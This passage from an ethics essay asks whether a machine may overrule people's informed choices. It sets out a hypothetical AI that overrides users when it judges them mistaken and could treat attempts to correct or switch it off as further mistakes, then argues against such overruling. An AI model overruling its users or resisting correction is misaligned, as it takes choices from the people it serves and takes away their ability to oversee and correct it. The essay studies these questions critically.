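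A defender of overruling could say that a sufficiently well-informed robot would know about the plan, so these are arguments for better machines, and that freedom of choice is only one good among several. But even that robot's measure of her good may omit something, and her refusal may be the only sign of the omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies depend on people being able to change the measure or switch the machine off. A machine allowed to overrule people whenever it thinks they are mistaken could treat an attempt to correct it as another mistake. Its errors would also affect more people than a doctor's, because the same program may make decisions for millions.

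For these reasons, better information seems to justify warning people and explaining the risk, but not overruling an informed choice. Stopping someone briefly is easier to defend when they seem to have a fact wrong, the harm would be permanent, and there is no time to tell them. A machine can also enforce limits that people set for themselves. If Sofia tells the app at noon to stop at eleven that night, it can refuse her at midnight, as long as she can change the rule the next day.
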